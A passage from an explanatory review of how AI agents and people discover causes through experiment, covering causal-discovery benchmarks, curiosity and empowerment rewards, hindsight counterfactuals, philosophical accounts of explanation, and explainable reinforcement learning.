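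Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, renamed the objects "nexioms" so that neither people nor models could rely on knowing the original task. They gave 102 adults and six language models four objects and let them test any combination for as long as they liked. The 16 possible sets of nexioms and two possible rules made 32 hypotheses. The table shows how often each group got both the rule and the objects right.

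| | Any nexiom is enough | All nexioms are needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |

The second rule is harder because one success gives less information. If a single object starts the machine, it must be a nexiom, but if two objects start it together, it takes further tests to find out whether either one would have been enough on its own.

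Samiei and colleagues conclude that language models still lag behind the best human explorers on the harder rule, but they chose those people for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and on the harder rule its successful attempts took about 10 tests, compared with 11 for people.

They also tested 204 more adults to see why active exploration helps. Under the harder rule, people who chose their own tests identified the nexioms 69% of the time, compared with 45% for people who watched those same tests and so had the same evidence. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% succeeded. Choosing a test seems to help people mainly when its result answers the question they had in mind.

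With only four objects, an agent can find the answer by trying nearly everything. Newer tests give agents more variables and a limited budget. Deb, Shah and Krishnan's *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) required agents to recover whole graphs. Its score combined the share of true arrows they found with the share of their proposed arrows that were true. A version of the PC algorithm that chose its own interventions scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 31.7% and GPT-5.4 22.9%, slightly below the 23.6% for a random graph. Deb and colleagues treat these results as a calibration of the benchmark, partly because its graphs had so many arrows that guessing worked fairly well.

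In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on the narrower question of which variables directly cause one outcome. The variables have random strings for names, so the agent can't guess the causes from what it has read. It can buy observations or more expensive experiments. To show that a cause is direct, the agent has to change one variable while holding the others fixed, as in Woodward's definition. Otherwise it might count the button as a direct cause of lamp Y when the button affects lamp Y only through lamp X.

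GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right set of causes in all 15 systems. Other models did much worse, largely because they didn't run controlled experiments, which hold the other variables fixed. Liu and colleagues showed this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 experimental results to work from. It found the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when the results came from controlled experiments, and in 9 when the experiments left the other variables free.

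Giving the same model 125 times the budget raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, but it still almost never held the other variables fixed. With the original budget, 90% of its errors involved variables it had never tested. With the largest budget, it tested every variable, and 81% of its errors involved variables it had tested without proper controls.

Changing the instructions helped more directly. Three models that had never thought to run a controlled experiment began to do so once they were given a written five-step procedure, and they then found the right causes 87%, 73% and 40% of the time.

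Across all the models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to poor experiments and the rest to misreading good evidence. Part of this imbalance comes from how they count errors. An agent that never tests a variable can't misread the result, so its error always counts as a failure to experiment. The comparison between 14 and 9 successes is better evidence, since only the data given to the model differs.

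A simple statistical script that ran one controlled experiment per variable found the right causes in 299 of 300 attempts on the same budget, so even GPT-6 Astra's perfect score doesn't require unusual insight. The score does show that a language model can find this strategy by itself, which most of the models tested did not.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could both find out why a system's output had dropped and repair it. Each agent was given a simulated greenhouse, data centre or other system, with about 25 controls and 15 experiments to find a repair. The descriptions were realistic, but Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles at random, so knowing how greenhouses work didn't help. A repair counted as acceptable if it achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the agent gave a mostly correct account of the causes.

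GPT-6 Astra met this standard in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Success depended heavily on the kind of problem. The next table shows how often the repair itself worked, leaving out the causal account.

| Problem | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden cause responds to only one control | 65% | 83% |
| One control improves the reported output but not the real one | 72% | 78% |
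| A control works only within a certain range | 37% | 72% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% |
| Two separate causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% |

GPT-6 Astra's figures come from six systems of each kind, with three attempts at each, so small differences mean little. But both models nearly always failed when the loss had two separate causes. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but didn't find the right dose or combination. When an agent tried a repair that worked, it almost always recommended that repair.

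Chen and colleagues also asked the agents direct questions, such as whether one variable affects another, and let them collect data to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% correctly but produced an acceptable repair in fewer than 4% of systems, so a model that can answer the causal questions it is given may not know which ones to ask. GPT-6 Astra did best at repairs but answered only 62% of the questions correctly. The way the researchers set up the agent probably explains part of that low score, because on a related set of questions GPT-6 Astra scored 41% with the same set-up and 77% with a simpler one.

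An agent can also solve a problem without finding the mechanism, so *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately. In its experiments, agents recovered the structure better when they combined observations with interventions, and many stopped investigating too early. Making the agents check their conclusions against the data reduced this early stopping.

### Rewarding agents for curiosity or control

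An agent rewarded only for completing a task has little incentive to run experiments that don't bring immediate reward. One remedy is to also reward experimenting. The simplest version rewards the agent for seeing something new, but the agent can then get stuck in front of a television showing static, because every frame is new and unpredictable.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, instead reward the agent for visiting states where uncertain parts of the causal graph matter. If the agent thinks an arrow is as likely to exist as not, visiting a state where that arrow matters earns 1 bit. Once the agent is 99% sure, the visit earns about 0.08 bits, so it explores elsewhere. The agent also learns separate graphs for different conditions. For example, pushing a door opens it when it is unlocked but not when it is locked.

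In a simulated chemistry task with unfamiliar states, this agent predicted 63% of outcomes correctly in one setting, compared with 58% for the best rival. The results varied so much between runs that this lead may be due to chance. Without interventions to check the arrows in its causal graph, the agent's accuracy fell to 48%. In a second type of graph, the checks made almost no difference. The full agent earned more reward than its rivals when it used what it had learned, with 13.8 compared with 11.2 in one task.

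*Empowerment* rewards control over outcomes, whether or not the outcomes are useful. It is the *mutual information* between an agent's actions and what follows, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

I(action; outcome) = H(outcome) − H(outcome | action)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. A light switch with two positions gives 1 bit of control, and a dimmer with eight distinct settings gives 3. A dial that sets the brightness at random gives none, because knowing how somebody turned it doesn't help to predict the light. Television static gives none for the same reason, so an agent that seeks empowerment will ignore it.

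Yiu and colleagues argue that seeking empowerment and learning causes go together, because an agent gains control by finding out which changes produce which effects. They point to classic experiments in which researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib. Three-month-old babies learned to kick to move the mobile, and kept kicking even once they were giving it only brief glances. In a later study, babies alternated between kicking and keeping still, which gave them less movement to enjoy but showed them what their kicks did.

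To test the idea further, Yiu and colleagues showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had a small, a medium and a large slot. On the first machine, the size of the slot determined the size of the star. The second always produced the same size, and the third a random size. If people use the slots equally often, the first gives about 1.58 bits of control over size and the other two give none.

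The participants then had to make things they hadn't seen the machines make. In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines themselves. One let them control size while brightness varied at random, and the other did the opposite.

| Task | Chance | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an extra small star (first study) | 33% | 46% | 81% |
| Make a dim light bulb (first study) | 17% | 48% | 69% |
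| Make an extra large star (second study) | 13% | 46% | 63% |
| Make an extra bright star (second study) | 13% | 42% | 70% |

Both age groups did better than chance on every task, so they could pick out the controllable feature and apply what they had learned to new sizes and objects. Adults did better than children throughout.

The evidence that people want empowerment for its own sake is weaker. When Yiu and colleagues asked participants which machine they would keep for making new things at work, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the one that gave control over size, a sensible choice for filling orders. When asked which they would keep to play with, 59% of adults still chose it, but only 31% of children did, about the rate expected by chance. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work.

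Yiu and colleagues tested people rather than artificial agents, and they say that a formal link between empowerment and causal graphs is still missing. The two lamps show why the link isn't automatic. Pressing the button gives an agent the same control over the lamps whichever way they are wired, so an agent that can only press the button gains nothing by learning the wiring. If it can also remove bulbs, it can light one lamp without the other, but which bulb it should remove depends on which lamp triggers the other. It then has a reason to learn the wiring, although a list of what happens after each action would give it as much control as a causal graph.

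## From predicting effects to explaining events

An agent that can predict the effects of its actions knows enough to choose well, but it may still be unable to explain why a particular event happened. Suppose it presses a lever on a box and a pellet drops. The press may have caused the drop, or the pellet may have been about to drop anyway. Two boxes can have the same probability of dropping a pellet after a press, and the same probability without one, yet differ in how often a pellet that follows a press would have dropped anyway.

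### Two boxes and a hidden coin

In both boxes, the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to press the lever. X is 1 if it presses and 0 if it doesn't. A second fair coin, U, lands inside the box where the agent can't see it, with U = 1 for heads. Y = 1 means a pellet drops.

In the first box, Y = U, so the lever does nothing and a pellet drops whenever the hidden coin lands heads. In the second box, Y is 1 exactly when X and U differ.

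| Lever | Hidden coin | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed | Heads | Pellet | Nothing |
| Pressed | Tails | Nothing | Pellet |
| Not pressed | Heads | Pellet | Pellet |
| Not pressed | Tails | Nothing | Nothing |

In either box, the agent gets a pellet half the time whether or not it presses, so it can't learn which box it is in, however many times it presses. But suppose it has just pressed and received a pellet. In the first box, the hidden coin must have landed heads, so the pellet would have dropped without the press. In the second, the coin must have landed tails, so the pellet would not have dropped without the press.

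Someone who could open the box and set the hidden coin would soon find out which box it was. But that is an extra intervention, and often nobody can set the hidden factors, such as the exact condition of a patient's immune system on a particular morning.

The boxes look identical only because the coins are fair. If the hidden coin favoured heads, pressing would make pellets rarer in the second box and make no difference in the first. But the same difficulty can arise without an exact balance. Suppose that pressing brings a pellet 75% of the time and waiting brings one 25% of the time. If pressing would work whenever waiting would, a third of the pellets that follow a press would have come anyway. If waiting would work only when pressing wouldn't, every pellet that follows a press is due to the press. The agent's records are consistent with both possibilities and everything in between. This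 is the gap between Pearl's second and third levels that the causal hierarchy theorem describes.

### Working out what would have happened

A *hindsight counterfactual* is what would have happened in a particular case under a different action, given what did happen. Schulte and Poupart set out Pearl's procedure for calculating one from a structural causal model:

1. Use everything observed in the case, including its outcome, to update the probabilities of the background variables. Researchers call this step *abduction*.
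2. Replace the equation for the action with the alternative action, and leave the other equations alone.
3. Calculate the outcome from the altered equations and the updated probabilities.

In the second box, a press followed by a pellet shows that U = 0. Setting X to 0 and keeping U at 0 makes the two equal, so Y = 0. If Y₀ stands for the value Y would have had without a press, then

P(Y₀ = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1) = 1 in the first box and 0 in the second

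In Schulte and Poupart's example, a healthy player close to the goal will score with a shot if the goalie is injured, but not if the goalie is healthy. The player doesn't know whether the goalie is injured, and both possibilities are equally likely. The player passes, and the team scores on the next play. Since only an injured goalie lets in goals, the goalie must have been injured all along, so a shot instead of the pass would certainly have scored. Before the pass, the player could only have given a shot a 50% chance of scoring.

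The update usually leaves some doubt. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that an injured goalie lets in 80% of shots and a healthy one 20%. After the team's goal, the probability that the goalie is injured rises from 50% to 80%. The probability that the earlier shot would have scored is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, assuming that luck on the two shots is independent.

### What-if questions and hindsight questions

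Schulte and Poupart divide Pearl's counterfactual level into two kinds of question. A *what-if* question includes what the agent did but not the outcome: "I passed. What if I had shot?" A *hindsight* question also includes the outcome: "I passed and we scored. What if I had shot?"

For an agent that learns from its own actions and observes what drives them, they prove that a what-if question has the same answer as an ordinary prediction. A player who knows their own health already knows why they passed, so the fact that they passed tells them nothing new about their chance of scoring. A coach who can't see who is injured does learn something from a pass. With the earlier invented figures, in which healthy players shoot more often and score more often, the two get these answers:

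| Question | Coach | Healthy player |
|---|---|---|
| How often do the shots that players choose to take score? | 42% | 50% |
| How often would shots score if everyone had to shoot? | 30% | 50% |
| How often would players who didn't shoot have scored by shooting? | 18% | 50% |

After a pass leads to a goal, even the player can't work out from past records alone how likely a shot would have been to score. The records show that half of all shots from this position go in, but those shots faced both injured and healthy goalies, and the team's goal has revealed which kind this one is. The player also can't look up how often a shot would have scored on plays where a pass led to a goal, because nobody can both pass and shoot on the same play. The player needs a model of how the outcome depends on things the player can't see.

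An agent may already have part of such a model. If it tracks the goalie's probable condition through a match, it can treat a later goal as evidence about the goalie's condition earlier on. This won't help with the boxes, because the hidden coin is flipped again each time. Only the equation for Y connects a pellet to the coin flip that produced it, and the agent can't tell from its experience which equation is right.

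Hindsight can also be useful in training. Schulte and Poupart describe 2024 work in which Sun and colleagues used hindsight counterfactuals to add imagined experiences to an agent's records, and found that the agent learned a good policy faster. After the pass and the goal, for example, the agent could add a record of having shot and scored. The benefit depends on having the right equations, since an agent that mistook one box for the other would add records of events that wouldn't have happened.

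### What an explanation has to contain

Bareinboim and colleagues place the question "why?" at the counterfactual level. Their example is whether braking hard prevented an accident. By this standard, an agent that can only predict the effect of braking can't explain why it didn't crash. Philosophers have proposed both easier and harder standards.

Woodward's account of explanation is among the easier ones to satisfy. *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) summarises it as the view that causal information explains because we can use it to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An action-effect model lets us answer such questions about general patterns. An agent that gets pellets on 75% of presses and 25% of waits can explain why pellets have been more frequent since it started pressing, but not why a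 particular pellet dropped.

The explanation is also shallow. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward contrast Newton's explanation of the tides with the remark that a car accelerated because Mary pressed the gas pedal. They accept both as explanations, but call the second superficial. "The pellet came because I pressed the lever" is superficial in the same way. A causal model that includes the click and the keeper who hears it lets us answer many more questions, such as what would happen if the keeper went home or somebody played a recording of the click.

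But people don't always want more detail. Lange and Kording explain a broken vase in two ways, first in terms of kinetic energy, stress and spreading cracks, and then by saying that the cat knocked it off the shelf. An owner who wants to protect the next vase needs to know about the cat. Yet Franklin-Hall argues that early versions of Woodward's theory allow both kinds of explanation but don't seem to show why the high-level kind would ever be better.

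#### Causes of a single event

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) defines explanation so that what counts as one depends on who is asking. The definition starts from an *actual cause*, which is something that caused a particular event, as opposed to something that tends to cause events of that kind.

Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. Removing just one match would not have saved the forest, so neither match would count as a cause if a cause had to be necessary for the event. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow other variables to be changed in the test too, within limits. If the second arsonist drops nothing, whether the forest burns depends on the first match, so the first match counts as an actual cause. The second counts by the same reasoning. So even a correct hindsight counterfactual isn't enough by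 itself to determine what caused the fire.

An explanation, on their account, gives the asker the information needed to identify an actual cause. It has to meet four conditions:

- The asker already knows that the event happened.
- In every situation the asker considers possible, the explanation would be enough to cause the event if it were true.
- It contains nothing superfluous.
- The asker doesn't already know it, but considers it possible.

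They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. A listener who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer, but not where he worked, needs to hear about his job. If the listener knows only about the job, the missing explanation is how asbestos fibres lead to cancer, and a listener who knows both needs no explanation.

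Explanations can also be partial. For example, Victoria has a tan and has been on holiday in the Canary Islands. The holiday would not explain the tan if the islands were cloudy and she tanned at a salon. If the asker thinks there is a 90% chance that the islands were sunny, the holiday is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9.

An action-effect model explains events poorly by this account. An onlooker who didn't see the agent press the lever might accept the press as an explanation of the pellet. But the agent can't tell whether the press was an actual cause, because its records fit both boxes and the press was a cause only in the second. An agent with a structural causal model can settle this if it has also observed enough to work out how the hidden coin landed. The agent would also need a model of its listener, since an onlooker who saw the press will want to hear about the machinery.

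Halpern and Pearl point out an odd consequence of their account. Sometimes a television has sound but no picture for no known reason. If we add a variable to the model for the unknown reason, the blank screen has an explanation under their definition, though this may not help anyone understand how the television works. They compare this with invoking gods and with naming a cluster of symptoms.

#### Mechanisms and laws

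Many philosophers of science would reject such an explanation because they think it should describe the *mechanism*, meaning the parts of a system and how they work together to produce the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a randomised trial, which can show that a drug brings about recovery without showing how. An action-effect model has the same limitation. A causal graph from lever to click to keeper to pellet adds the intermediate steps, but many mechanists would also want to know where the parts are and how each step unfolds in time.

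Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. According to the same encyclopedia entry, Carl Craver considers even the Hodgkin–Huxley model of how nerve cells fire only a sketch of a mechanism, because it doesn't specify the molecular processes that open and close the cell's channels. His critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

Michael Strevens offers a rule for what an explanation should leave out. He starts with all the physical influences on an event and removes or weakens each one as far as possible while the event still follows. If a rock breaks a window, the explanation keeps the impact but omits the details that determine how each shard flies. Scientists can treat part of the system as a black box, provided there is a suitable physical mechanism inside it. This seems the most sensible of the demands for mechanism. It would let the agent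 explain a pellet by citing the click and the keeper without an account of the keeper's brain, though describing how the brain works would make the explanation deeper.

An older approach bases explanation on general laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes Carl Hempel's version as concerned only with logical form, without requiring a physical connection between the explaining facts and what they explain. Halpern and Pearl object that this loses the direction of explanation. Given the angle of the sun, we can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from its height, or its height from the length of its shadow, but only the height explains the shadow. An agent that could forecast perfectly might still make the mistake of citing an effect to explain its cause. Neither of the agent's models would meet Hempel's standard, because a regularity about one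 lever in one box is not a law of nature.

### AlphaFold and the claim that control requires understanding

Critics of machine learning worry that it offers competence without understanding, as programs solve problems that people still can't explain. Richens and Everitt reply, based on their theorem on robust agents, that robust control requires "understanding", in the sense of having learned a causal model. They also conclude that people could extract this model from a sufficiently capable controller.

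They illustrate the worry with AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A protein starts as a loose chain and folds into that shape. AlphaFold can predict the final shape very accurately, but it doesn't explain how the protein gets there.

Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, tested whether structure prediction programs had learned anything about how proteins fold. They recorded the successive shapes that AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs produced before reaching a final prediction, and compared them with laboratory data on 170 proteins. Of these, 90 fold in a single step and 80 pass through an intermediate shape.

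The best of the seven other programs scored 0.68 at telling the two kinds of protein apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple rule using only chain length scored 0.74. Outeiral and colleagues had just one run per protein for AlphaFold 2, so they didn't place it on this scale. Its accuracy was 61%, compared with 66% for chain length. They found that the pathways predicted by the programs as a group didn't match the measured folding speeds or the intermediate shapes.

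This is good evidence that the programs don't reach their answers the way proteins fold. It is weaker evidence about what the programs have learned, because the recorded shapes are steps in a search for the answer, and most of the programs weren't designed to imitate folding. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) argue that AlphaFold has learned an approximation of the energy that makes one shape more stable than another. In the commentary *Machine-Learning Model Reveals Protein-Folding Physics*, Nourmohammad, Pun and Visani suggest that the program might therefore help explain the physical principles of folding. AlphaFold could have learned this approximation without imitating the folding process, because the energy could show which shape a protein settles into without showing how long it takes to get there or where it pauses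 on the way.

The theorem covers only agents that perform well under a very large range of interventions, so AlphaFold isn't a counterexample. AlphaFold predicts a protein's usual final shape. It doesn't have to predict what will happen if somebody heats the solution or holds part of the chain in place halfway through folding. A program that could also handle every change of that kind would need much more information about folding.

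The weak point in Richens and Everitt's argument is the word "understanding". The model they prove an agent must have learned is a causal Bayesian network, which covers interventions but not hindsight counterfactuals. In the two-box example, an agent might have to guess whether a pellet has dropped. The variables are X and Y, and the hidden coin can be left out because it affects only Y. Every intervention on X and Y has the same results in both boxes, so an agent that adapts perfectly to all of them can make the same guesses in both. It meets the theorem's standard for understanding without being able to explain why any particular pellet dropped.

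The claim is much more plausible by Woodward's standard, since a causal Bayesian network lets us answer many questions about what would be different if conditions changed. It is less certain that people would understand more. With an extracted network of thousands of variables, a biologist might be able to answer every question about interventions on a cell and still have no idea how the cell works.

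### Explaining what an agent did

People who use a trained agent often want to know why it acted as it did. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, built a system that answers "why?" and "why not?" questions about model-free agents, which have no model of their environment. The researchers supply a causal graph in which each arrow is labelled with an action, and the system learns equations for the arrows from the agent's experience during training.

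One of their agents plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. To explain an action, the system follows the arrows from that action to the agent's goals. For instance, building supply depots makes a larger army possible, and a larger army destroys more enemy units and buildings. To avoid overwhelming people, the system mentions only the first and last links of a long chain.

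If a person asks why the agent didn't build barracks instead, the system simulates the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice and reports how they differ from the actual ones. In their example, the agent has one supply depot, while the simulated conditions include three. The system replies that building a depot to have more depots is more desirable because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. In Schulte and Poupart's terms, this answers a what-if question, because the simulation starts from the current state and doesn't use the observed outcome.

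Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Each person watched clips of the game with one kind of explanation or none, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned nothing.

| Explanations shown | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
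| Which variables the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants scored significantly higher with the simpler causal explanations than with either alternative, but the lead of the more detailed version could be due to chance. The gain was modest. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned almost nothing from watching, and those with the best explanations were still often wrong. Participants rated the causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than the ones that listed variables, but they didn't trust the agent significantly more.

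These explanations describe how the game responds to the agent's actions, and are based on the assumption that the agent acts to bring about those results. The agent never uses the graph or the equations. The system could give the same explanation even if the agent had learned to build depots because of some quirk in its training. Madumal and colleagues tested whether their equations could predict the agent's next action. The best version was right 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot. Accurate prediction makes an explanation more plausible, but as with AlphaFold, it doesn't show that the explanation describes how the agent reached its choice.

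### Testing whether an explanation is correct

A false explanation can still persuade people, so it is better to test an agent's explanations on a system whose workings the researchers already know. ACED and CausaLab do this by checking the agent's account of the causes as well as its success at the task. An agent can't pass these tests by happening on an action that works and making up a reason afterwards.

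Both tests are about what is going on in a system, rather than why the agent acted. To test an agent's explanation of its own action, researchers would have to change the factor it gives as its reason and check whether it then acts differently.

Simulators also let researchers check an agent's answer to a hindsight counterfactual by replaying the event with the same random numbers and a different action. Dasgupta and colleagues used the same idea in training, rewarding agents for correct counterfactual answers. Outside a simulator, nobody can give an agent that feedback, because a patient, for example, can't both take a drug and not take it on the same day.

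### Learning from explanations

Agents can also learn from explanations that somebody else provides. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents to find the odd one out among several objects, such as the only green one. During training, the environment produced short explanations of what the agent was looking at and why its choice was right or wrong. The agent had to predict these explanations, rather than receive them as inputs, as an extra task alongside earning rewards. It got no explanations in the final tests.

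In one experiment, the correct object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which of the three mattered. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, which was the easiest feature to learn. Agents whose training explanations mentioned only one of the features chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

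Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether explanations could help agents learn to experiment. Each episode had four rounds, and the same feature determined the reward in all of them, but the agent didn't know which feature it was. In the first three rounds, the agent had a magic wand that could change an object's colour, shape or texture. The agent could make an object unique in one of these features, choose that object and see whether it earned a reward. In the last round, the agent had no wand, a different object was unique in each feature, and the right choice earned ten times as much as in the earlier rounds.

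Agents trained on rewards alone failed to learn this task, while agents that also predicted explanations learned it well. Further tests help to show why:

- In the harder episodes, agents learned nothing without explanations of why a choice was right or wrong. Descriptions of the objects weren't enough.
- Explanations had to relate to what the agent had just done. True statements about other objects in the room didn't teach it to experiment.
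- Giving the agent explanations as inputs didn't help, possibly because it could ignore them. It couldn't ignore something it had to predict.

The explanations in the wand task named the feature that counted, so they gave the agent causal information it would otherwise have had to work out from rewards. But the feature changed from one episode to the next, and in the test the agent had to discover it with the wand. The explanations had therefore helped it learn a way of finding causes, not just memorise answers.

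In the experiment with colour, shape and texture, the agents depended on the teacher to identify the right feature. All three features predicted the reward equally well in training, and the agents adopted whichever one the explanations mentioned. If only shape had really mattered, explanations that mentioned colour would presumably have misled them, and nothing in their training would have exposed the mistake. The agents also needed many repetitions of similar explanations, partly because they were learning the language at the same time, whereas a person who already knows the language can often learn from a single explanation.
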